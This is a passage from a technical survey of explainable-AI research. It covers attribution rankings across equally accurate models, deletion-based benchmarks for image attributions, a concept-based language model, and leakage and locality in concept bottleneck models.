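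Sometimes it is possible to calculate how many queries are enough. Suppose the output's slope never exceeds L, and we want to know whether the output changes by at least ε anywhere within a range of width δ. Such a change has to build up over a distance of at least ε/L on each side of its peak, so it affects at least a share 2ε/(Lδ) of the range, or half that if the peak is at the edge. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the share is at least 0.4 away from the edges, so five random queries miss the change with probability at most 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

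The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries detect a change more than 90% of the time. An additive model needs far fewer. If the total changes by 0.01, at least one of the ten feature functions must change by at least 0.001, so one can search each function separately. By the same reasoning, around 1,150 queries are enough, even if the peak is at the edge of the range.

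A guarantee about a whole region is also more useful than a score. Günther and colleagues study rules such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments". They show that such a rule is informative even for decision trees of unlimited depth if every input that satisfies it gets the same class, but not if only 99% of them do.

### Equally good models with different rankings

The problems above concern a single trained model. Another problem arises when several models fit the data about equally well but rank the features differently. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose error on a dataset stays below some limit.

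Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give an example with four features, of which x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.75. The outcome, apart from some noise, is a function that simplifies to

−4 cos(2x₁) − 4 cos(2x₂) + 1.5x₃

Laberge and colleagues trained five accurate networks on this data and explained their predictions for one input at which x₁ and x₂ had the same value. Since the function treats these two features alike, they should get equal scores. Instead, x₂ ranked above x₁ for four of the networks and below it for the fifth, which was the second most accurate.

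Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such disagreement rules out a ranking with three desirable properties:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance score.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of attributions adding up.

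The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Suppose the features are income and debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say income above the ratio. If the ranking is stable, it places income higher for every model. But by assumption, some model scores the ratio higher, and the ranking is not faithful to that model.

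Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. The core theorem needs no assumption beyond the premise. The check establishes that the conclusion follows from the premise, but it doesn't establish whether a given set of trained models satisfies the premise.

Caraker and colleagues say that an earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues proves that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

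### Does a constrained architecture remove the disagreement?

Caraker and colleagues support their premise with a symmetry argument. They consider two features that can be swapped without changing the distribution of the data. If a model gives the first feature a higher score, swapping the connections from the two inputs produces a model with the same expected error but with the two scores swapped. The argument holds for any class of models that allows this swap.

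Linear models allow it, so the constraint that avoids the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues gives no protection here. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, and both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. A model that shifts some weight from one feature to the other,

(1 + d)x₁ + (1 − d)x₂

has a mean squared error of 2(1 − ρ)d². With d = 0.1, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9. The error is 0.02 if the features are uncorrelated, but only 0.001 if their correlation is 0.95. With d = −0.1, the error is the same and the ranking is reversed.

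This calculation also shows that the effect of correlation is less simple than the theorem's usual summary suggests. Two uncorrelated features of equal importance can also change places in the ranking, though with a greater loss of accuracy, because the symmetry argument doesn't use correlation. Caraker and colleagues nevertheless list zero correlation as a way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. High correlation is also not enough for a reversal when the features differ in importance. If the true weights are 1.5 and 0.5, reversing the order means shifting more than 0.5 from one feature to the other, which adds at least 0.025 to the error even at a correlation of 0.95. Caraker and colleagues likewise found no reversals in a loan dataset whose correlated features differed clearly in importance.

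None of the constraints that make attributions exact rules out the exchange. An additive model is still additive after two of its curves are swapped. Swapping input weights adds no biases to a bias-free network and doesn't change the degree of a polynomial network. Laberge and colleagues developed their method for handling disagreement partly for linear and additive models, where the same problem arises.

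A constraint can remove the symmetry if it treats the features differently. In P-NET, two genes that belong to the same pathways can still be swapped, but genes with different connections generally can't. The ranking of genes with different connections may therefore be more stable, but it partly reflects the connections the designer chose. Two arbitrary pixels can't be swapped in a convolutional network either, because it applies the same filters at every position. Separately trained networks may still rank pixels differently for other reasons.

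Another option is to use a training procedure that always produces the same model. Least squares usually gives a single best linear model for a given dataset, so the random seed has no effect, but a new sample of data can still reverse the ranking. The designer can also remove one of the correlated features, which changes the predictions, or report a single score for the whole group. According to Caraker and colleagues, the group's total importance is stable even when the order within it changes.

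### Averaging over models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train many models with different random seeds, average the size of each feature's SHAP values over all of them, and rank the features by these averages. It doesn't change the model that makes the predictions. The number of models needed to keep the risk of a wrong order at 5% is about

2.71 × σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. If σ is twice Δ, 11 models are enough. For two closely related tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset, Δ was only about 0.15σ, which requires around 120. Caraker and colleagues report that the order of these two stopped changing once they averaged 50 models. However, they had trained only 50, so every average of that size used the same models.

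Averaging produces a ranking that doesn't order every pair of features. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value, and the correct result is a tie. With a limited number of models, the averages differ slightly by chance, so the user has to test whether the difference is significant before ranking one feature above the other. A group of five interchangeable features has 120 possible orders, and the averaged ranking leaves all of them open. Caraker and colleagues argue that little of value is lost, because retraining would have changed the order within such a group anyway.

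Laberge and colleagues are more cautious, keeping only the comparisons on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. In their example, all five networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, so the method keeps those comparisons but leaves the order of x₁ and x₂ open. Averaging would have put x₂ first, with a score of 4.65 against 3.90 for x₁. They prove that every comparison their method keeps also holds in the averaged ranking. However, a single model that disagrees can block a comparison, so the result depends on how much error the user tolerates.

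The right approach depends on whether the user wants to understand the data or a particular model. A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease has little use for a ranking that another training run would reverse. US lenders, by contrast, must tell a rejected loan applicant the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest naming income and debt ratio jointly when their averages tie. That statement would stay the same after retraining, but the debt ratio may have counted for very little in the model that rejected the applicant.

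## Deletion experiments comparing constrained and ordinary classifiers

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about a model by running it on altered inputs. Researchers can check an attribution the same way with a deletion test, which removes part of an input and compares the change in output with that part's attribution.

In the usual deletion test for images, the tester blacks out pixels a few at a time, from the highest attribution score down, and records the probability of the class after each step. The faster the probability falls, the better the attribution. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order.

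### Two faults of deletion tests

A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters using a network whose weights were set by hand, so the researchers knew which pixels it used. The network counts the pixels of a few chosen colours and names the most common one. In one version, other colours have no effect. In another, unfamiliar colours trigger extra units with random connections, which imitates erratic behaviour. The researchers ranked attribution methods by how well they identified the pixels the network used, then ranked them again with three common tests. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

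| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Erratic response to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (deletes random sets of pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Erratic behaviour made all three tests less accurate, and the insertion test became useless. None of them recovered the true ranking even without it.

The scores also can't be compared across models. Suppose that removing the same pixels lowers one network's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 and another's from 0.6 to 0.3. The second network has the lower curve only because it was less confident to begin with. *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) reports that insertion and deletion scores differed between models even when the attributions were random.

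Retraining the network on images with deleted pixels makes its training data include such images. But if the attribution method determines which pixels to delete, each method requires a separately retrained network. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, for example when the deleted pixels form the outline of a fish.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a score that avoids both faults. It divides each image into a 4 × 4 grid of tiles and works as follows:

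1. Train the network for another 30 passes through ImageNet, replacing one random tile with zeros in half of the images.
2. Take a test image, delete each tile in turn, and record how far the logit of the correct class drops.
3. Add up the attribution within each tile.
4. Rank the 16 tiles by drop and by attribution, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average this correlation over all test images.

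Because the deleted tiles are chosen at random, the choice carries no information about the class, and the same network can be used for every attribution method. Using ranks makes the score comparable across networks. For example, doubling all the logits doesn't change it. If four tiles have drops of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and attributions of 5, 1, 2 and 0, only the middle two are out of order, and the rank correlation is 0.8.

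Ranks also don't measure the size of an effect. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) warns that a related score can be high even when the drop is arbitrarily small, as long as the drop grows consistently.

Hesse and colleagues compared general attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with the built-in explanations of two constrained networks, a B-cos network and BagNet-33. The B-cos network aligns its weights with the input, and BagNet-33 adds up scores from patches of 33 × 33 pixels. The table shows some of the results, with ImageNet accuracy before and after step 1.

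| Network | Attribution | Score | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gradient times input | 0.070 | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | Built-in contributions | 0.314 | 75.9% | 75.8% |
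| BagNet-33 | Built-in patch scores | 0.797 | 64.2% | 68.4% |

Grad-CAM generalises class activation maps by weighting each late feature by its average gradient. Without the extra training, it came first among the general methods with 0.342, ahead of Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline at 0.261. The extra training reversed their order, so some of Grad-CAM's lead came from the unfamiliar images.

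The ranking of methods hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues used a different random seed or filled the deleted tiles with noise or a blurred image. With 64 tiles instead of 16, the ranking was similar, but most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

The extra training may alter the network it is meant to test. For ResNet-50, the probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, much less than the 0.133 difference between ResNet-50 and another standard network, VGG-16. BagNet-33 probably changed more, since its accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points. Even after this training, deleting the most damaging tile in each image lowered the B-cos network's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.3%, compared with a fall from 76.9% to 54.0% for ResNet-50. The B-cos network may not have fully adapted to blank tiles. It may also depend more on single tiles.

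### Does the score favour a sum over patches?

BagNet-33's high correlation follows partly from its architecture. If each of the network's patches lay entirely within one tile, deleting a tile would lower the logit by the total score of that tile's patches, minus the score the network gives to the same number of blank patches. The blank score is the same for every tile, so subtracting it doesn't change the tiles' order, and the correlation would be exactly 1. In a standard 224 × 224 image, only about a quarter of the patches lie within a single tile. The others cross a border, which may be why the correlation is 0.797 and not 1.

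An ordinary network can combine distant tiles in ways that a BagNet can't. Imagine an image in which tiles a and b each show a fish and tile c shows some water, and the logit for "fish" is

4 × max(a, b) + c

where each letter is 1 if the tile is visible and 0 if it is deleted. Deleting either fish changes nothing because the other remains, while deleting the water lowers the logit by 1. The exact Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1. They rank the tiles in the opposite order to the drops, so they score −1, the worst possible result. Yet they correctly predict that deleting both fish lowers the logit by 4.

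Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single-deletion tests assume features act independently, which may not be true of the real network. A BagNet comes close to meeting this assumption, so its scores predict the effect of a deletion. A low test score is harder to interpret on an ordinary network, because the attribution may be wrong or may describe the effect of deleting several tiles together. Deleting random combinations of tiles would help distinguish these two explanations.

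Using the 16 measured drops as the attribution also gives a perfect score on any network. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) shows a milder form of this. It closely reproduces the two Integrated Gradients scores, at 0.194 and 0.252, but finds that Kernel SHAP does best, because Kernel SHAP also queries the network with parts of the image deleted. Kernel SHAP lost its lead when the test used other kinds of alteration on a different dataset.

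### Accuracy and attribution quality

Hesse and colleagues also varied the design of ordinary networks and checked whether the scores of most attribution methods rose or fell.

| Change to the network | Accuracy after step 1 | Effect on attribution scores |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 to 152 layers | 70.6% to 78.8% | Fell |
| Wider layers in ResNet-50 | 76.9% to 78.5% | Fell for most methods |
| No batch normalisation in ResNet-50 | 76.9% to 75.1% | Rose for every method |
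| No remaining bias terms either | 75.1% to 73.3% | Rose further for almost every method |

Batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the values within a layer, adds constants as bias terms do. Removing these constants makes gradient times input complete, meaning that the attributions sum to the classifier's output. In the experiment, it also made the attributions better at predicting the effects of deletions. In VGG networks, extra depth also lowered scores on the deletion test, and removing normalisation and biases raised them for almost every attribution method.

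When Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy, the more accurate networks generally had lower scores. They describe this as the first large-scale confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The size of the trade-off depends on the design. For the same gain in accuracy, adding layers lowered the score more than widening them did. The B-cos network scored higher than any general method on ResNet-50 and was only 1.1 percentage points less accurate. BagNet-33 was 8.5 points less accurate, and its much higher score is partly due to its form suiting the test.

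### Tests with known or impossible relevance

Artificial images allow cleaner deletions. *FunnyBirds* (2023) presents 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can redraw it without any one of these. No species lacks a part, so a bird with a missing wing can't be mistaken for another species. In Hesse and colleagues' version of the test on a ResNet-50, general methods scored between 0.48 and 0.59. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline scored highest, whereas the best baseline on photographs was noise.

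Other tests, such as the grid pointing game, check where the attribution falls. B-cos networks did well in the grid pointing game, but it counts any attribution outside the target class's photograph as an error, even if the other photographs affected the logit. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows a grid with two breeds of dog in which features of one dog contribute to the logit for the other breed.

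The DiFull test passes each of four photographs through the network separately and calculates each class's logit from only one of them, so any attribution to the other three is certainly wrong. Two of the photographs show the same class, so the test also reveals whether a method highlights everything that looks like that class, even if the network didn't use it.

Rao and colleagues tested ordinary convolutional networks. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because it averages gradients over the whole grid and applies the result everywhere. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scored almost perfectly, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. B-cos contributions would also pass, because a disconnected pixel has a zero entry in the matrix that summarises the network. DiFull can expose a bad method but can't show that B-cos contributions are better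 than Integrated Gradients.

In the pointing game, by contrast, Integrated Gradients on the input pixels placed positive scores outside the right photograph nearly as often as inside it. Much of this was fine-grained noise, and on VGG19, blurring the attribution map over a wide area raised its pointing-game score above Grad-CAM's. Part of the advantage of B-cos networks in this game may therefore come from less noisy maps, and blurring can remove some of the noise without a new architecture.

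Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG19, but not on the version with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that normalisation centres the values around zero, which makes the signs of the contributions close to random and moves the information about direction into the constants it adds. This could also help explain why removing normalisation raised the scores that Hesse and colleagues reported.

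### Changing only the classification layer

Training can change attributions as much as architecture does. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained image networks and trained a new linear classification layer on top, once with cross-entropy, the usual training objective, and once with binary cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. In the spam filter from the first section, an email with two links and one exclamation mark has a spam logit of 2 and an ordinary logit of 1. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes them to 7 and 6, but the probability of spam is still 73%, and the filter's predictions stay the same for every email. However, Integrated Gradients now attributes 5⅔ of the spam logit to the exclamation mark instead of ⅔, and still attributes 4/3 to the links. These scores are correct for the new logit, but 5 of the exclamation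 mark's 5⅔ comes from the term added equally to both classes.

Gairola and colleagues built two classification layers that differed only by such a shift. They explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides credit for the output backward through the layers. The explanations scored 65.7% in the pointing game for one layer and 11.9% for the other.

Binary cross-entropy turns each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability, so training penalises evidence that raises the logits of wrong classes. Switching to it improved the pointing game scores of ResNet-50 networks with several kinds of pretraining:

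| Pretraining | Ordinary network, LRP | B-cos network, built-in contributions |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% to 92% | 43% to 80% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% to 80% | 48% to 81% |
| BYOL | 48% to 66% | 43% to 71% |
| CLIP | 19% to 51% | Not listed |

The change had little effect on accuracy. On three vision transformers, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.4. After the change, predictions were also more stable in most cases when Gairola and colleagues deleted the least important pixels first. For gradient times input and Grad-CAM, localisation improved consistently only on B-cos networks.

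B-cos contributions are exact whether the network is trained with binary cross-entropy or cross-entropy, but the objective determines how much of a logit is specific to its class. Böhle and colleagues trained their B-cos networks with binary cross-entropy, whereas standard pretrained networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, so some of the difference in the pointing game may be due to the objective. Subtracting the average attribution over all classes would remove the effect of a shift shared by all the logits, at least for methods that satisfy linearity.

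The constraint still had its own effect. When Gairola and colleagues replaced only the linear layer on an ordinary DINO network with three B-cos layers, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1%, and the pointing game score of Integrated Gradients rose from 70% to 89%. Ordinary multi-layer classifiers lowered the pointing game score on ImageNet, so extra depth alone can't explain the improvement.

### Training a language model for the intervention

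Step 1 of the single-deletion score prepares the network for blank tiles before their effect is measured. Madsen and colleagues require such preparation for any attribution to be faithful, a condition they call validity. Their other condition, agreement, requires that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the measured change in the logit after an intervention, Δ̂ is the change the attribution predicts without running the altered model, and ξ is the tolerance.

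Madsen and colleagues' language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to restore words that have been replaced with a mask symbol. They score input words using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. In training, each word is either whole or masked, never a mixture, so the model was trained only on the two ends of the path from mask to word. This contradicts their statement that the path runs through states the model was trained on.

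Validity also doesn't guarantee agreement. In the example with two fish, the Shapley values would mispredict the effect of removing one fish even if the network had been trained on every combination of deleted tiles. Agreement has to be measured or proved for each kind of intervention.

Madsen and colleagues can prove that deleting a concept from the sum that makes up a logit changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, because each logit is a sum of concept contributions and a remainder. Steering is a different intervention, which adds a concept's direction to the model's earlier layers and lets the later layers process the result. To test steering, they generated text for 72 concepts and had another language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read.

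| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training that included steering, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering the pretrained model expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. Some less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the absence of this intervention during training.

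They tested that explanation with two training runs that were identical except that one included short phases of steering. These phases raised the concept rating from 1.21 to 1.24 and the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14, and left benchmark results almost unchanged. The gain in quality supports the validity condition, although prompting the pretrained model still gave better text.

Madsen and colleagues also measured how much of each logit comes from concepts, using the absolute sizes of the contributions. The share rose from 85% after pretraining to 88% after the further training and 89% after instruction tuning. These figures include concepts that the model learned without labels, so named concepts account for less. Removing the part that doesn't come from concepts would raise the share to 100%, but they kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

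Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect on performance. Smaller models trained with and without the concept layer provide better evidence, and their performance loss from the layer didn't grow with computing power. However, the concept layer made up as much as 89% of the parameters in the smallest models. This limited their performance, so the apparent improvement with scale is probably steeper than it would be among larger models.

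## Testing whether concept and prototype units mean what they are said to mean

The concept contributions in Steerling-8B are exact even if a concept's label is wrong. A reader can learn something about wings from the contribution of a unit labelled "wing pattern" only if the unit responds to wings. The same is true of nodes named after genes or pathways. For image classifiers, researchers have tested whether units match their labels by tracing the units back to the pixels, changing the training labels and editing the images.

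### Reading a concept bottleneck model in two steps

A concept bottleneck model, a design Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two parts. The first, g, turns the input x into a score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wing" or "bone spurs present". The second, f, predicts the class from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Users can also intervene by replacing a wrong concept score with the right value and running f again.

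There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and never sees the scores that g produces.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and a chosen weight sets how much errors on the concepts count relative to errors on the class.

A reader can explain a prediction in two steps. The step from concepts to class is often easy to explain because f is usually a single linear layer, so each concept contributes its score times its weight. The step from the input to a concept needs a post hoc method because g is usually an ordinary deep network.

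*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) applies both steps to CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts. The paper uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which on a linear layer amounts to multiplying scores by weights. For a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed to the prediction. The largest contributions were 6.04% for white upperparts, 5.83% for yellow as the main colour and 5.39% for a multicoloured tail, so no short list of concepts explains the prediction.

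The first step also depends on a baseline, because multiplying scores by weights gives an absent concept almost no credit. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) instead compares each concept's probability with its average over the training images. With this baseline, the strongest evidence for a rose-breasted grosbeak was the lack of a solid pattern on the belly and breast.

### Attribution maps for bird concepts

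In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined the second step on the same bird photographs. They chose images for which the models had predicted the concept correctly and mapped the concept back to the pixels with Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. Independent and joint training gave the same result.

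Furby and colleagues measured the error over a whole validation set rather than a few example images, using the points that CUB provides to mark each body part. They calculated the distance from the highest-scoring pixel to the part that the concept describes. With LRP, the average was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide, and with Integrated Gradients it was about a third larger. A pixel chosen at random would be 114 pixels from the centre of such an image on average, and further from any other point, so LRP did little better than chance. Yet the model predicted 96.85% of the concept labels correctly. Maps for different concepts often looked alike, and the bird's eyes were the most common highlight.

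One possible reason is that, in this version of CUB, every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, whether or not the labelled parts are visible. Male and female mallards share all their labels even though they look different. A network that recognises a mallard by its head can therefore predict the label for its leg colour without using the image of the legs.

Concepts that always occur together cause a similar problem, even when someone labels each image separately. If every bird with a black crown also has a black throat, the network can't learn from the training data which of the two it should use. Alternatively, the network may use the right part but the attribution method may fail to show it. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing attribution methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

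### Changing which concepts occur together

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) used artificial pictures of three playing cards to distinguish between these explanations in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*. The concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the rank of the hand in three-card poker. In one version, the three cards are drawn at random from all 52. In another, the hands are balanced across the hand ranks, so some cards appear together more often. In the third, each hand rank always has the same three cards, just as each species in CUB always has the same labels. This version uses only 11 cards in six combinations.

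Furby and colleagues measured what share of the positive LRP relevance for a card fell on that card. An even spread over the three cards would give 33%. In the first two versions, most concepts scored between 70% and 80%. A network of the same design trained without concept labels scored 30% to 40%. In the third version, most concepts scored low. Concept accuracy did not reveal this problem, because the model still predicted 99.99% of the concept labels correctly, slightly more than in the other versions.

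The exceptions support the explanation based on co-occurrence. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn from the labels which was which. The four of clubs appeared with two different pairs of cards, and its map highlighted the right card. The five of clubs also scored well, but for the wrong reason, since the maps for the five of diamonds and ten of hearts highlighted that card too.

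LRP worked here, so LRP alone probably doesn't explain the scattered maps for birds. It may still work less well on photographs than on flat cards that are always fully visible. The third version also had fewer concepts and combinations than the others, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving every image in a class the same labels. Furby and colleagues conclude more narrowly that concept labels need to be accurate and to occur in many combinations.

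Their results on chest X-rays were less clear. They trained two groups of models on the CheXpert dataset, the first with labels for each image and the second with only the images that had the most common combination of labels. Maps from the second group highlighted much the same area for every concept. Maps from the first differed between concepts and often fell within the areas that radiologists had outlined. But the best average share of relevance inside those outlines was just under 40%, and for lung opacity the second group scored higher. This may be because those models had the five-of-clubs problem again and used the area of lung opacity to predict everything. Software had extracted the training labels from written reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present, so many labels were probably wrong.

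### Editing the image outside the concept's region

Attribution maps are indirect evidence of what a concept unit responds to. A more direct test is to change pixels that shouldn't matter to the concept and see whether its score changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call a concept predictor local if it relies only on the part of the input needed to determine the concept.

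One test blacked out one body part at a time in the bird photographs. Covering the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail that was no longer visible. This test doesn't use an attribution method, so it independently confirms that the bird models drew on the wrong parts of the image. The difference was clearer but still small on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. Covering the object itself changed the score by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for unrelated objects.

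Another test used artificial images in which each position holds either a triangle or a square, chosen independently of the others. A network can't predict one shape from another, so co-occurrence can't explain a failure. All the networks learned the task perfectly. Raman and colleagues then searched for the change outside a shape's position that would alter that shape's score the most. On average, the score shifted by at least 0.4 for every network and by over 0.9 for those with seven layers. Greater depth increased the shift even when they kept the number of weights or the area of the image that a unit can see the same.

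Varied labels are therefore not enough to make a concept local in the worst case. But this test is severe, because a targeted search can find small changes that mislead most image networks, and the resulting images may look nothing like the training data. The test shows that distant pixels can change the score, but not that they do so in ordinary images.

Raman and colleagues also varied how many of the label combinations the network saw in training. They measured the largest difference in a concept's score between images with the same label for that concept. With half of the combinations, the difference was 0.06 for the artificial shapes and 0.14 for birds and everyday scenes. These differences were smaller than with a quarter of the combinations. Leaving out combinations also leaves out training images, so part of this effect may come from the amount of data.

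### How leakage distorts a concept's importance

A concept score can also carry too much information. Leakage occurs when a score tells f more about the class, or about other concepts, than the true concept label would. For the class, this means

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the concept score, C the true label, Y the class, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

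Suppose two species both have a wing bar, and a network gives "wing bar" a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.8 for the second. Both scores correctly count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. But f can compute 20 × (score − 0.85), which is 1 for the first species and −1 for the second. An attribution from concept to class gives "wing bar" all the credit for separating the two species, even though both have one. The attribution is correct about the score f received, but it misleads anyone who relies on the unit's name.

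Leakage and a failure of locality can occur separately. A network may predict tail colour from the head without its score carrying more information than the true label, and a network that looks only at the tail may still encode the species in the decimals of its score.

Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in models that predict the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts. They trained versions with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that receives that concept's true label and no image. The table shows the typical error in the severity grade.

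| Training | One concept, range over the ten | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels only | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept score predicted the grade almost as well as all ten together, and much better than that concept's true label could. The score must have carried information about severity unrelated to the concept it was named after. Independent training does not reward g for encoding such information, because it trains g without class labels.

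Margeloiu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on the bird data to measure how important each concept was to the class, and compared the results with those for the predictor that uses true labels. Agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. Leakage may not be the only cause, because many bird concepts are correlated and, as Caraker and colleagues showed, equally accurate models can rank correlated features differently. The joint model was also trained with a weight of only 0.01 on concept errors, and Margeloiu and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on this choice.

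### The 2026 dispute about benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers treat it as a fault to remove. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model with no concept for "scales" will struggle to identify reptiles, however well it predicts the concepts it has. To build an accurate model, designers have to let the missing information reach f some other way.

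Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the class, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for errors that f makes when all the concepts have their true values.

The main example is a bird classifier with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with the 22 concepts alone, and predicted the concepts about as well. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independently trained models with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a version of the classifier without the additional penalty shared 2.01 with the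 independent model.

This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their usual weights, but weaker evidence that they explain the predictions, because 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points in accuracy means that the unnamed units changed the outcome for at least a quarter of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but says that the same is true of models without leakage when their list of concepts is incomplete. I don't think that is right, because if f is linear and receives only concept scores without leakage, the concepts account for its whole prediction, even if they don't account for the bird's species and the prediction is often wrong.

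Extra information can be in unnamed units beside the concepts or inside the concept scores themselves. When f is linear, the unnamed units have their own contributions, and their total can be reported as a remainder, as Madsen and colleagues do for Steerling-8B. Extra information inside the wing-bar score can't be reported separately, because it is part of the same number as the concept.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions of Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, don't make corrections safe. They proved that even when a model satisfies one condition exactly and the other as closely as one likes, correcting a concept can increase its error by any amount.

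Suppose the correct output is 1 when a wing bar is present, and the model adds a wing-bar score of 0.7 to 0.3 from an unnamed unit. The output is correct because the unnamed unit makes up for the error in the wing-bar score. If a user corrects that score to 1, the unnamed unit stays at 0.3, and the output becomes 1.3.

Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 lowered the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than before any correction. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that raises the error, reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small, with the worst increase in the model's loss averaging 0.0054 without the second penalty and 0.0004 with it. These figures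 are averages over many images, so a correction could do more harm on a single image.

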